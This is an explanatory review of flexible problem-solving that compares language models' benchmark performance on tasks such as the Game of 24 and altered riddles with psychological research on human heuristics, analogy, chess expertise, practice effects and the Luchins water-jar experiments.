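# Measuring flexible problem-solving in AI systems against human problem-solving

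## Problems, strategies and language models

Flexible problem-solving is the ability to use several methods, choose the one that suits the problem, and switch to another when it fails. Psychologists have long studied this ability in people. Whether artificial intelligence (AI) has it is now a question too, because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, solve mathematical, scientific and programming problems that most people find hard. Many researchers treat these models' test scores as signs of progress toward a machine with the full breadth of human mental ability. Most of these scores count right answers and give little information about how the system reached them. A system with one good method can therefore score as well as a system with many, until it faces a problem that its method does not fit.

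### What counts as a problem

In cognitive psychology, a problem consists of a start state, a goal and a set of permitted moves that turn one state into another. This idea owes most to *Human Problem Solving*, a review of the theory as of 1970 by the AI pioneers Simon and Newell. In their account, the solver moves through a *problem space*. Each point is a state of knowledge, meaning what the solver knows about the problem at that moment. At each step, the solver chooses a state to continue from and a move to try there. Simon and Newell estimated from recordings of people thinking aloud that solvers get through only about ten states a minute, so even a few thousand states are too many to search exhaustively. People instead use *heuristics*, rules that narrow the search without guaranteeing a solution. One is means-ends analysis, which favours moves that shrink the difference between the current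 state and the goal.

A *strategy* is a procedure for reaching a solution. Two procedures count as different strategies only if they differ in the decisive step, not just in wording or in the order in which the solver writes things down. Simon and Newell give the example of a tennis club that has 109 entrants for a knockout tournament and wants to arrange the pairings to play as few matches as possible. One strategy is to compare possible draws, but there are far too many. Another is to notice that each match eliminates exactly one player and that 108 players must be eliminated, so every draw takes 108 matches and there is no need to compare them.

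Simon and Newell admitted they could explain only in fragments how people find the helpful way of seeing a problem. Ohlsson (2012) still placed heuristic search at the centre of what psychologists know about unfamiliar problems, but found the theory "seriously incomplete" because it does not explain where problem spaces and search strategies come from.

The tennis problem is *well-defined* because its start, goal and moves are explicit. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists the requirements for such a problem. There must be a definite test for a proposed solution, which a machine could apply, and a way to represent every state and every legal move. The solver's knowledge must fit into that representation, and all of this must take only a practicable amount of computation. If the problem involves acting on the real world, the representation must also get the laws of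 nature right. Designing a house is an *ill-defined* problem, since it meets almost none of these requirements. At the outset the architect has no fixed test of success, may begin from the floor plan or the façade, and may think of a new material halfway through.

Simon denied that there is a sharp line between well-defined and ill-defined problems. Choosing a single chess move looks well-defined, but over a whole game the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. He even suggested that all problems in the world are ill-defined until someone prepares them for a solver. This matters for testing because test questions have usually been prepared already. Solving a prepared problem is still real problem-solving, though. Simon and Newell pointed out that a person who has solved one chess problem already has the right problem space for the next one, but still finds it hard.

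### The Game of 24

The Game of 24 is a small, well-defined problem, but it is enough to show how strategies can differ. The player gets four numbers and must make 24 from them using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with each number used exactly once. Each move replaces two numbers with the result of combining them, so the game takes three moves. *Heuristic Classification of Thoughts Prompting (HCoT)* (2026) classes the game as well-defined because its initial state, operations, goal and costs are easy to specify. Psychologists and AI researchers both use it, which makes it convenient for comparing people with machines.

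A player trying to make 24 from 4, 4, 6 and 8 can search forward by combining two numbers at a time and looking at what is left. Adding 4 and 8 leaves 4, 6 and 12. Subtracting 4 from 6 then leaves 2 and 12, which multiply to 24, so (6 − 4) × (4 + 8) = 24. There are six pairs to choose from at the first move, and each pair yields up to six results, since subtraction and division each give two depending on the order. That makes at most 36 first moves, then 18, then 6, or 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 complete sequences. At ten a minute, a person would need more than six hours to try them all.

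Another player remembers that 24 = 4 × 6 and works backward from there. Using one of the 4s as the first factor leaves 4, 6 and 8 to make 6. Since 8 − 6 + 4 = 6, the solution is 4 × (8 − 6 + 4). The decisive step for this player was replacing the original goal with an easier one, whereas the forward player judged combinations as they turned up. Writing the forward player's solution as (4 + 8) × (6 − 4) only swaps its factors and does not count as a new strategy.

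Working backward can fail too. If the player had kept the 6 and tried to make 4 from 4, 4 and 8, they would have failed, because no combination of those numbers gives 4. They would then have had to notice that this was impossible and try something else.

In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, and used a language model to turn the transcripts into maps of each player's search. In only 9% of the 4,947 attempts analysed, players worked backward by setting themselves an intermediate goal, most often a pair of factors of 24. Players solved the puzzle in 65% of attempts with one such goal, compared with 53% of attempts with none. This is at best suggestive evidence that working backward helps, because nobody assigned players to do it, and those who did may have been better players or had easier numbers.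 The pattern also weakened or lost significance when Wurgaft and colleagues had other, more error-prone models map the same transcripts.

Software can also combine the two directions. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which a language model explores up to three steps forward from the four numbers and one step backward from 24. The puzzle is solved if the two explorations meet.

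A solver may do neither and simply recall the answer. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) uses these four numbers, 4, 4, 6 and 8, as its example of the game and gives the solution (6 − 4) × (4 + 8). *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) prints the same solution with every intermediate step. A model whose training text included such papers could reproduce the answer without searching. Or the solver may follow a *practised routine*, a sequence of steps that repetition has made fast and nearly automatic. *Heuristic Classification of Thoughts Prompting (HCoT)* took six of the game's common solution patterns from a website for players, and an experienced player might try such patterns in the same order every time.

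### Language models and their tests

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections to reduce its errors. In post-training, developers refine the model with more specialised examples and with rewards for desirable output.

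A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. For 4, 4, 6 and 8, it might be the forward player's three equations. Writing steps down helps with many problems, but a model that only writes forward can't go back and change its first step. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, gave 100 fairly hard Game of 24 puzzles to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. With chain-of-thought prompts, it solved 4% of them, and in about 60% of its attempts, the first equation already made it impossible to reach 24.

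Yao and colleagues then wrapped the same model in software that had it propose several next moves and rate whether each could still lead to 24. The software kept the five highest-rated candidates at each step, and success rose to 74%. These figures are out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but they still clearly show that a score measures the model together with its *harness*, the software around it during a test, which controls what information the model retains and which tools it has.

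Developers have since moved much of this work into the model itself. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "a sugar cube" and gives a made-up justification for each line. A reasoning model considers a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, rejects the first two because being up high or drowned has little to do with how people make or use them, and chooses the coffee bean. In 2025, reasoning models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

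Researchers compare models using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Yao and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. An answer scores if it is a valid equation that equals 24 and uses each number exactly once, regardless of how the solver found it. Benchmarks also become less reliable once they are public, because their questions and answers can end up in the training text of later models, a problem researchers call contamination.

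Some benchmarks are used to measure progress toward *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means AI that matches the breadth of human cognitive ability, though definitions vary. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, a co-author of the 2026 paper, coined it independently in 2001. The paper divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and problem solving. It proposes testing AI systems on private tasks for each faculty and comparing the results with a *human baseline*, the measured performance of a stated sample of people on the same tasks under the same conditions.

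Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure what a system accomplishes, not how, which lets them apply the same measures to systems of any design. Their scheme includes cognitive flexibility as one of the "executive functions" that serve goal-directed behaviour. But they list a system's typical problem-solving strategies among its "propensities", what it tends to do rather than what it can do, and leave those for other research to measure.

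### What a correct answer leaves open

Suppose three solvers all make 24 from 4, 4, 6 and 8, and so get the same score. One searched forward, one recalled the answer, and one used a fixed routine of aiming for 4 × 6. If the 8 becomes a 10, the solver who relied on recall has no answer to retrieve, and the routine fails because no arrangement of 4, 4, 6 and 10 produces a 4 and a 6 to multiply. The solver who searches forward can still find 4 + 4 + 6 + 10. Even the written solution to the original puzzle would not have shown which method each solver used, because a forward search can find 4 × (8 − 6 + 4), and a player can reach (6 − 4) × (4 + 8) by working backward from 2 × 12.

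This difficulty is as old as AI research. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) described the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs in symbolic logic. They gave it 52 theorems from a textbook in order and let it store each one it proved. It proved 38, including a later theorem that took about ten seconds. When they cleared the earlier theorems from its memory, it could not prove that theorem. When they restored a single useful one, it found a proof in fifteen minutes, but the proof took three steps instead of one. A list of the theorems it proved would not have shown how much the ten-second proof depended on the stored theorems.

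Newell and colleagues knew the standard objection that two systems can do the same thing by different processes. They replied that a program that produces the behaviour is strong evidence for the theory behind it, especially when no program based on a rival theory can do the same. In 1958 the only fully specified rival was exhaustive search, which by their estimate would have needed hundreds or thousands of years to find proofs that the Logic Theorist found in minutes. Simon and Newell later wrote more cautiously that showing a program can match human performance is "only a first step", since predicting that a rabbit will come out of the hat does not explain how it got there. Their earlier reply is even weaker for language models, because there is now always the rival explanation that the problem, or one much like it, may have been in the training data.

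Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, showed that similar overall scores can hide large differences between models and people. They took 30 well-known riddles and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the horse. In the altered version, the cowboy leaves on Monday, so solving it only requires counting the days. Across both versions, nine language models averaged 68% correct and 100 people averaged 66%. The models got 85% of the originals and 51% of the altered riddles right, while the people got 51% and 81%.

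Memory seems to explain part of the models' pattern. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the opening of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. All nine models answered without extended reasoning, so the experiment does not show how well reasoning models do when they reason at length. The models also differed a good deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped looking for a trick on most of the altered riddles, while each of the others still found tricks in more than a third.

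## How people use heuristics, stored knowledge and practised routines

People solve problems by searching, remembering, and following steps that practice has made nearly automatic. Psychologists have mostly studied these separately, using puzzles for heuristics, chess and physics for stored knowledge, and long drills of very short problems for routines. Their experiments therefore show more about how each works alone than about how one person combines them.

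### Searching with heuristics

The Tower of Hanoi is a standard puzzle for showing how heuristics guide a search. It has three pegs, A, B and C. In a small version, three discs are stacked on peg A, from the largest at the bottom to the smallest at the top. The solver has to move the stack to peg C, one disc at a time, without putting a disc on a smaller one. Each disc can be on any of the three pegs, so the problem space has only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states, but it is still easy to keep returning to the same states.

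*Hill climbing* is the simplest heuristic. The solver always makes the move that leads to the state closest to the goal. If the solver measures closeness by the number of discs on peg C, moving the small disc to C raises the count from zero to one, and moving the medium disc to B leaves it at one. The solver must then take the small disc off C to make room for the large disc, but a hill climber won't do that because the count would drop to zero. Hill climbing takes very little memory, but it gets stuck when the solver has to move away from the goal before reaching it.

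*Working backward* starts from the goal instead. The large disc has to end up at the bottom of C. When it moves there from A, no other disc can be on A or C, so the small and medium discs must both be on B. The solver now has the easier problem of getting two discs onto B. In most problems, the goal doesn't determine the step before it so clearly. In the Game of 24, the last step could be 4 × 6, 3 × 8, 20 + 4 or 30 − 6, so a player who works backward has to guess which one to aim for.

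In *means-ends analysis*, the solver compares the current state with the goal, picks the most important difference and looks for a move that would remove it. If that move is not yet possible, making it possible becomes a subgoal, which the solver pursues in the same way.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the most important difference between the starting position and the goal is that the large disc is on the wrong peg. To move it from A to C, the solver must first get the other two discs onto B. The medium disc can't go to B until the small disc has moved to C. Nothing is on top of the small disc, so the solver can start by moving it.

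| Move | Disc | From and to | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | A to C | Frees the medium disc |
| 2 | Medium | A to B | Uncovers the large disc |
| 3 | Small | C to B | Empties peg C |
| 4 | Large | A to C | Removes the most important difference |
| 5 | Small | B to A | Frees the medium disc |
| 6 | Medium | B to C | Removes the next difference |
| 7 | Small | A to C | Completes the stack |

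Seven moves is the minimum. Move 3, which stopped the hill climber, causes no trouble here because it serves a subgoal. However, this method relies on memory, because the solver already has three nested goals in mind before making the first move, and every extra disc adds one more.

In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon built means-ends analysis into a program called the General Problem Solver (GPS). Unlike their Logic Theorist, GPS kept its method separate from its knowledge of any one problem. A user described the objects and the permitted operations. The program had a table that linked each kind of difference between the current state and the goal to the operations that could reduce it. GPS could then use the same method on the Tower of Hanoi or on a proof.

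The reference page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reprints part of a run in which GPS had to turn a logical expression into "(Q or P) and R". By its twelfth goal, it had reached "(P or Q) and R". It compared the two expressions, found a difference in the left-hand part, applied a rule that swaps the letters, and stopped because the result matched the target. Earlier in the run, it had dropped a subgoal because it was no easier than one already on its list. Without such a check, a program that keeps creating subgoals may never finish.

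GPS solved puzzles and short proofs but no real-world problems, because the number of possible sequences of operations grew too fast for it to narrow the search enough by comparing differences. Before it could start, a person also had to decide what counted as a state, an operation and a difference. That takes a few minutes for the Tower of Hanoi, but it would be most of the job for the architect in Simon's example, who has no fixed test of success. GPS therefore showed that one method can work on several well-defined problems, but not that a general method is enough without knowledge of the subject.

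### Drawing on stored knowledge

People can use knowledge by analogy, adapting the solution of an earlier problem to a new one. The best-known test of this uses the psychologist Karl Duncker's radiation problem. A doctor must destroy a stomach tumour with rays and cannot operate. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour will also kill the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays harm neither. A good solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 participants found this solution, both with prompting from the experimenter.

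In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked students how a doctor could use rays to destroy a tumour without harming the healthy tissue around it. Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will go off under a large force but not under a small group, so the general sends a small group down each road and has them all arrive at once. Similarly, the doctor can aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. To use the story, a reader has to represent both problems, match their parts (the fortress to the tumour, the army to the rays), and carry the solution over. In one experiment, all the students who read a story knew that it might contain a hint. Of the 47 who read about the fortress, 76% gave at least part of the converging-rays solution, compared with 8% of the 50 students who read no story.

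Other students in that experiment read a version in which the general splits up the army for an impressive parade. The solution was almost word for word the same, but the general's problem was less like the doctor's, and 49% of these students succeeded. A closer match between the problems was not essential, but it helped, so the students were not just copying the answer.

A later experiment tested separately whether people can use an analogy and whether they notice it unprompted. Students memorised three stories, one of them about the fortress, for what they thought was a memory test, and then tried the radiation problem. When the instructions mentioned that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students found the full solution. Without that hint, only 3 of 15 found even part of it, and two of those three said they had not thought of using the stories. The groups remembered the fortress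 story about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 statements, so the second group did worse because nothing told them the story was relevant.

These groups were small, but the pattern has held up. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, as summarised by Pedone (2001), about 10% of people found the solution with no story, about 30% found it after reading one, and roughly another 50% found it once they got a hint. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* also found that a hint clearly improved performance.

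People notice analogies more often when they have seen the same idea in several forms, but this effect is fragile. Needham and Begg (1991) describe one study in which people who had read two similar stories applied them to a problem without a hint. In another, people didn't do this because a different experimenter handed them the problem in a different ink and typeface. In a third, reading three stories worked better than reading one, but only if people made specific comparisons among the three.

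An analogy can also narrow a search too much. In Gick and Holyoak's first comparison, students who had read about the fortress offered an average of 1.2 other ideas for treating the tumour, compared with 2.1 for students who had read no story. Only 2% of the fortress group thought of protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28% of the others. This resembles mental set, the tendency to repeat a familiar method when a better one exists, though here the familiar method was a good one. A misleading story did more harm, as 8 of 10 students who read about a general digging a tunnel suggested operating, which the problem rules out.

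Chess players build up stored knowledge over years. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, or perhaps fewer, but choose better ones to consider. They could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. In positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master lost this advantage, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

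Chase and Simon proposed that players remember *chunks*, groups of pieces that they recognise as a unit. Short-term memory holds only a few items, but one item can be a label for a whole group in long-term memory. To find the chunks, Chase and Simon timed the gaps between pieces as players rebuilt a position. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other tended to be neighbours, to have the same colour or to defend each other. After a longer pause, the next piece was usually little more related to the last one than chance would predict. By this measure, the master's first chunk in a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces, the amateur's 2.6 and the beginner's 2.4. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were chains of pawns, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour.

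Chase and Simon expected all three players to recall about the same number of chunks, but the master averaged 7.7 per position and the others 5.7 and 5.3. They suggested that the master might be grouping chunks into something larger, or filling gaps from general knowledge of chess. Later experiments support the idea of larger groups. When masters rebuilt positions on a computer screen, they placed up to 15 pieces as a single chunk, and players usually recalled no more than three chunks.

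Stronger chess players also recall random boards slightly better than weaker players, although textbooks often report no difference. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players beat the weakest in all but Chase and Simon's. The advantage is about one extra piece for every 400 rating points, compared with about five for real positions. This fits the theory that players recall positions by recognising familiar patterns, since someone who knows more patterns will find more of them by chance on a random board.

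In physics, stored knowledge affects how a person first reads a problem. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a term of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems, without pencil and paper, by how they would solve them. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. The undergraduates tended to group problems that involved similar objects. All eight put together two problems about rotating discs, and seven put together two about blocks on slopes. The PhD students grouped problems by the law of physics needed to solve them. Six of them paired two problems that had no objects in common but both required conservation of energy. The PhD students also took longer, about 45 seconds a problem compared with 30, perhaps because identifying a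 law takes more work than noticing an object such as a slope.

Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. In one, a block falls onto a spring, and the solver must find the spring's maximum compression. One expert thought of conservation of energy as soon as she read that the block was dropped from a height. A novice connected the block with the formula for weight and the spring with the formula for spring force, and set the two equal.

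The novice's equation is wrong because it gives the point where the forces balance, and the block is still moving fast when it passes that point. If a 1 kg block falls one metre onto a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, conservation of energy gives a maximum compression of about 15 cm, whereas balancing the forces gives about 1 cm.

Experts and novices differ less sharply than these cases suggest. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre asked both groups which problems have similar solutions. Experts judged mainly by principle, but superficial similarities clearly made their judgements worse. Novices relied mostly on such similarities but could also use principles.

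### How practice builds routines

Practice also makes people faster, which a theory of search alone does not explain. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, argued that Newell and Simon's framework could describe the general structure of human thought but needed an extra element, *strength*, to account for improvement with practice. In Anderson's theory, ACT*, a skill consists of condition-action rules, or production rules, of the form "if this is the situation, then do that". A rule gains strength as the person uses it.

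According to this theory, most skills begin as facts that the learner can state. A pupil reads that to solve x + a = b, you subtract a from both sides. Faced with x + 7 = 12, the pupil has to recall the instruction, work out that a is 7, and then do the subtraction. After enough examples, the pupil has a rule that can be used without recalling the instruction: if the equation has the form x plus one number equals another, subtract the first number from the second. Since the rule is not specific to 7 and 12, the practice should help just as much with x + 9 = 15. Rules that regularly follow one another can also merge, so that one step replaces several.

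Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, proposed that practice can make people faster without improving the procedure they use. In this theory, a person who attends to a problem automatically stores a separate memory of it, called an *instance*. When the same problem comes up again, all its instances race against each other and against the original calculation, and the first to finish supplies the answer. Neither the calculation nor the retrieval of any one instance gets faster, but as instances accumulate, the fastest one tends to finish sooner.

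Dice show why. The average roll of one die is 3.5. If you roll two dice and keep the lower number, the average is about 2.5. With three dice it is about 2.0, and with four about 1.8. Each extra die lowers the result, but by less than the one before. Logan proved that under fairly general conditions, the same thing happens with memories, and that the average time should follow a *power function*:

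RT = a + b × N^(−c)

RT is the response time, and N is the number of times the person has met the problem. The constant a is the time that practice cannot remove, such as the time to see the problem and press a key. The constant b is how much practice can shorten the response, and c sets how quickly it does so.

Logan tested his instance theory of automatization with alphabet arithmetic, in which people check equations such as A + 2 = C. Beginners count through the letters, taking about one second plus 400 to 500 milliseconds per letter. Each participant practised 80 equations, seeing each one 72 times over 12 sessions. For true equations that add 2, fitting the 
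power function a + bN^(−c) to response times, where N is the number of times an equation has been presented, gave a = 384 milliseconds, b = 2,052 milliseconds and c = 0.317.

| Times the person has met the equation | Predicted time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 384 + 2,052 = 2,436 |
| 2 | 384 + 1,647 = 2,031 |
| 10 | 384 + 989 = 1,373 |
| 36 | 384 + 659 = 1,043 |
| 72 | 384 + 529 = 913 |

The second encounter with an item saves about 400 milliseconds, while the last 36 encounters together save only 130. In Logan's simulations of a race between calculating an answer and remembering it, memory was soon faster in most races. Averaged over various speeds of calculating and remembering, calculation was faster in 21% of races after 16 encounters and 16% after 32.

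The theory also implies that practice on one problem should help little with another, and an experiment on word recognition supports this. People decided whether four-letter strings were English words. Over 16 rounds, they became much faster at judging strings they kept seeing but only slightly faster at judging new ones. If they had mainly been improving a general procedure for recognising words, they should have sped up about as much on the new strings.

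The alphabet experiment also produced a result that the theory did not predict. For equations that add 5, learning sped up abruptly after about 24 encounters. Many participants said they had deliberately memorised these equations because they took the longest to count. Logan, who also tried the task, remembered E + 5 = J by thinking of the psychologist E. J. Gibson. So some of the improvement came from a decision to change strategy, which does not fit a smooth learning curve.

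Rickard trained people on invented kinds of arithmetic until they answered entirely from memory, which took about 60 encounters with each problem. A single power function did not fit the whole course of learning, but one fitted the period of calculating and another fitted the period of remembering. Delaney, Reder and Staszewski (1998) also concluded, in *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement*, that a power function describes learning within each strategy but not for the task as a whole. An average over many trials can therefore look like steady improvement at one method when people have switched to another.

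Rickard took these results as evidence against Logan's race model and proposed that people can carry out only one of the two strategies, calculating or remembering, at a time. In a race, people don't have to choose between the strategies, because both run and the faster one supplies the answer. If only one can run, something has to select it before the answer is known, so a theory of practice also has to explain how that selection happens.

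Anderson's and Logan's theories have become more similar in the role they give memory. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) accept that people who begin by applying rules come to retrieve particular examples, and they count better performance on repeated problems among the most compelling evidence for this. People probably learn both rules and examples. A pupil who has practised equations can solve one with new numbers, which remembered answers alone would not allow, but may also recall the answer to a familiar one, such as x + 7 = 12, without working it out.

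### Combining the resources

A physicist who solves the spring problem in full will probably use all these resources within a minute or two. The physicist recognises the type of problem and recalls the law that applies, conservation of energy. With the numbers above and d as the compression in metres, this law gives 500d² = 9.8 × (1 + d).

The physicist now wants d by itself, but d appears on both sides of the equation and is squared on one of them. Moving all the terms to one side removes part of the difference between the equation and that goal, and leaves a form that the quadratic formula can solve. This is a small example of means-ends analysis. The physicist then applies the formula as a practised routine and recalls the multiplications in it from memory.

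The formula gives two answers, 0.15 and −0.13. The routine doesn't determine which one to keep, so the physicist has to go back to the situation and see that a negative compression would mean the spring had stretched.

Someone else might solve the same problem with a different mixture. A student who doesn't recognise the type of problem may list every formula that mentions a spring and look for one that contains the unknown. A lecturer who has set the problem for years may remember the answer. Whether a problem calls for search or recall depends on the person's history as well as the problem, so nobody can tell which from the wording of a test question alone.

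A chess master can consider no more moves than an amateur and still play better. The master recognises familiar patterns, which bring a few promising moves to mind, and then checks what would follow from each. If none of them works, the master has to look further, with less help from memory.

Researchers disagree about how much of expertise comes from each source. A common estimate is that a chess master knows about 50,000 chunks, but critics have called that too high. Chase and Simon's memory test cannot resolve the disagreement because it measures how well players remember a position, not how well they choose a move. The test shows that masters have stored many patterns, but the claim that these patterns explain their strength also depends on de Groot's finding about search.

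### Whether insight is a separate process

Sometimes a person who is stuck on a problem suddenly sees the answer. Psychologists call this *insight*, and they disagree about whether it needs its own mechanism. One view is that the solver's representation of the problem leaves out the crucial idea, so more searching is useless until a special, largely unconscious process reorganises the problem. The opposing view is that ordinary search and memory are enough, and that the solution seems sudden only because people are unaware of most of what led to it.

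The radiation problem supports part of each view. Duncker found that more people thought of the converging rays when the problem used the word "particles" instead of "rays", presumably because particles are easier to imagine dividing up. So the way people represent the problem affects which solutions they think of. But Gick and Holyoak's recordings of people thinking aloud show that a sudden answer can have an ordinary source, in this case a story they had just read. Of the ten students who read about the fortress in their first experiment, seven stated the whole solution at once without prompting. Some of the seven could say little about how they had reached it.

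An older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier shows that people may not notice what helped them solve a problem. Participants had to tie together two hanging strings that were too far apart to hold at the same time. When the experimenter brushed against one string as if by accident and set it swinging, many participants thought of tying a weight to a string to make a pendulum. They rarely mentioned the hint unless they had worked out the solution in stages.

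People also report that answers come to them after they have put a problem aside, an effect known as incubation. Gick and Holyoak found no sign that a break alone helps. Ten students worked on the radiation problem, memorised an unrelated story and tried again. The nine who had failed at first all failed again, though the sample was too small to rule out a small benefit. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people useful analogies during a break from insight problems without telling them the analogies were relevant. People noticed some of the connections and solved more problems as a result. At least some incubation therefore happens because people come across something helpful while a problem is still unsolved.

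These experiments show that no special mechanism is needed to explain solutions where a clue supplied the missing idea. The organiser in Simon and Newell's tennis example is harder to explain because, without any clue, they stop comparing draws and count the players to be eliminated. Those who think no special mechanism is needed can say that people search among ways of representing a problem just as they search among moves. But they would then have to say which heuristics guide that search, and Ohlsson found that the theory does not specify them.

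## What makes problem-solving flexible

Solvers sometimes have to find a new way of seeing a problem, but more often they already know several ways to solve it and must choose one. They are flexible on a given kind of problem if they have at least two strategies for it, usually choose well between them, and switch after a failure. This flexibility may not extend to other kinds of problems, since someone can be flexible in arithmetic but rigid in chess. Whether a choice is good depends on the standard used, such as accuracy or speed, because the most accurate method may be the slowest.

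### Four parts of strategy use

Lemaire and Siegler (1995), in *4 Aspects of Strategic Change*, followed French second graders through the year in which they learned to multiply single digits. They measured the children's speed, accuracy and strategies three times, and separated four things that can change as a child learns:

- which strategies the child has, such as adding 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 to work out 4 × 6, or recalling that it makes 24
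- how often the child uses each one
- how quickly and accurately the child carries out each one
- how well the child's choices fit the problems

An average score mixes all four. Suppose a child takes ten seconds to solve a problem by adding and two seconds by recalling the answer. If the child adds on 80% of problems, the average time is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 seconds. If the child later adds on only 40%, the average falls to 5.2 seconds, although neither strategy has become faster.

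The fit between strategies and problems is the hardest part of flexibility to measure. A child who recalls the answer to 2 × 3 but uses repeated addition for 7 × 8 may be choosing well, but a researcher can't tell without finding out how the child would have done with the other method. Children also tend to recall the answers they know best, so recall looks more reliable than it would if they used it on every problem. One remedy is the choice/no-choice method, in which people solve problems both with strategies they choose and with strategies the experimenter assigns.

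Of the four parts, only the range of strategies and how well the chosen strategies fit the problems count as flexibility as defined above. A child who gets faster at adding sixes, for example, has improved without becoming more flexible. The four parts also leave out switching strategies after one fails, because they describe choices across many problems and this switching happens within a single problem.

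Robert Siegler's earlier work on addition showed why it matters to record strategies one problem at a time. Children use several strategies during the same period rather than simply replacing each one with a better one. For 3 + 9, a child might count from one, count up three from nine, work out 3 + 10 − 1, or remember the answer. The same child may use different strategies on different sums, or even on the same sum on different days. As children learn, the number of strategies they use tends to grow, then shrink as they drop the weaker ones.

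Patrick Lemaire and colleagues counted nine strategies that adults use to add two-digit numbers, including several ways of splitting the numbers up. For 47 + 36, one person might add the tens and the units separately, while another adds 30 to 47 and then adds 6. It is debatable whether these two methods differ in their decisive step, so the number of strategies counted depends partly on how finely the researcher distinguishes them.

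### Luchins's water jars

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published what became the best-known test of whether people fit their method to the problem or repeat a familiar one. Participants have three unmarked jars, A, B and C, and unlimited water, and must measure out an exact amount. After a simple example, they get five practice problems that can all be solved by filling B, then pouring off enough to fill A once and C twice (B − A − 2C). Later problems allow a shorter method, A − C.

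| Jars A, B and C | Goal | B − A − 2C | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 (works) | 18 (fails) |
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 (works) | 20 (works) |
| 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42 (fails) | 25 (works) |

Without practice, most people use the short method on the 23, 49, 3 problem, but after practice most do not. *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) reports that in one of Luchins's groups of college freshmen, 77% of solutions to the first two problems that allowed a shortcut used the long method. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* reports that when the long method could not work, many participants gave up and said the problem was impossible.

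Pressure made children less flexible in Luchins's school experiments. In one experiment, 58% of children failed the problem that required the short method. In another, the experimenters timed the children, told them the test would affect their grades, and remarked that younger classes were faster. In that group, 97% (95 of 98) failed it.

Even in this simple task, it is hard to ensure that only one method works. A table in the Japanese paper *同一問題による同一大学・同一学部学生の15年間の変化* (2006) shows that filling C from B nine times also leaves 100 in the first problem. That takes nine pours instead of three, so few people are likely to use this method, but a program that tried every combination would find it.

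Luchins believed that the amount of practice made no difference after the first problem. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this by giving 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems. The students then tried two problems solvable by either the long or the short method, one solvable only by the short method, and two more solvable by either.

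| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the short method on both of the first two problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the problem that required it | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used it on both of the last two problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

The groups averaged only 13 or 14 students, and 40 practice problems may also have made people tired or bored. Still, the overall trend is clear, and it contradicts Luchins. It also doesn't support the idea that people regain flexibility once a routine is automatic enough to leave them time to think, at least within 40 problems.

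A count of right answers would not have shown most of the differences in the students' methods. Of the 81 students, 79 got both of the first two problems right, but only 24 used the short method on both.

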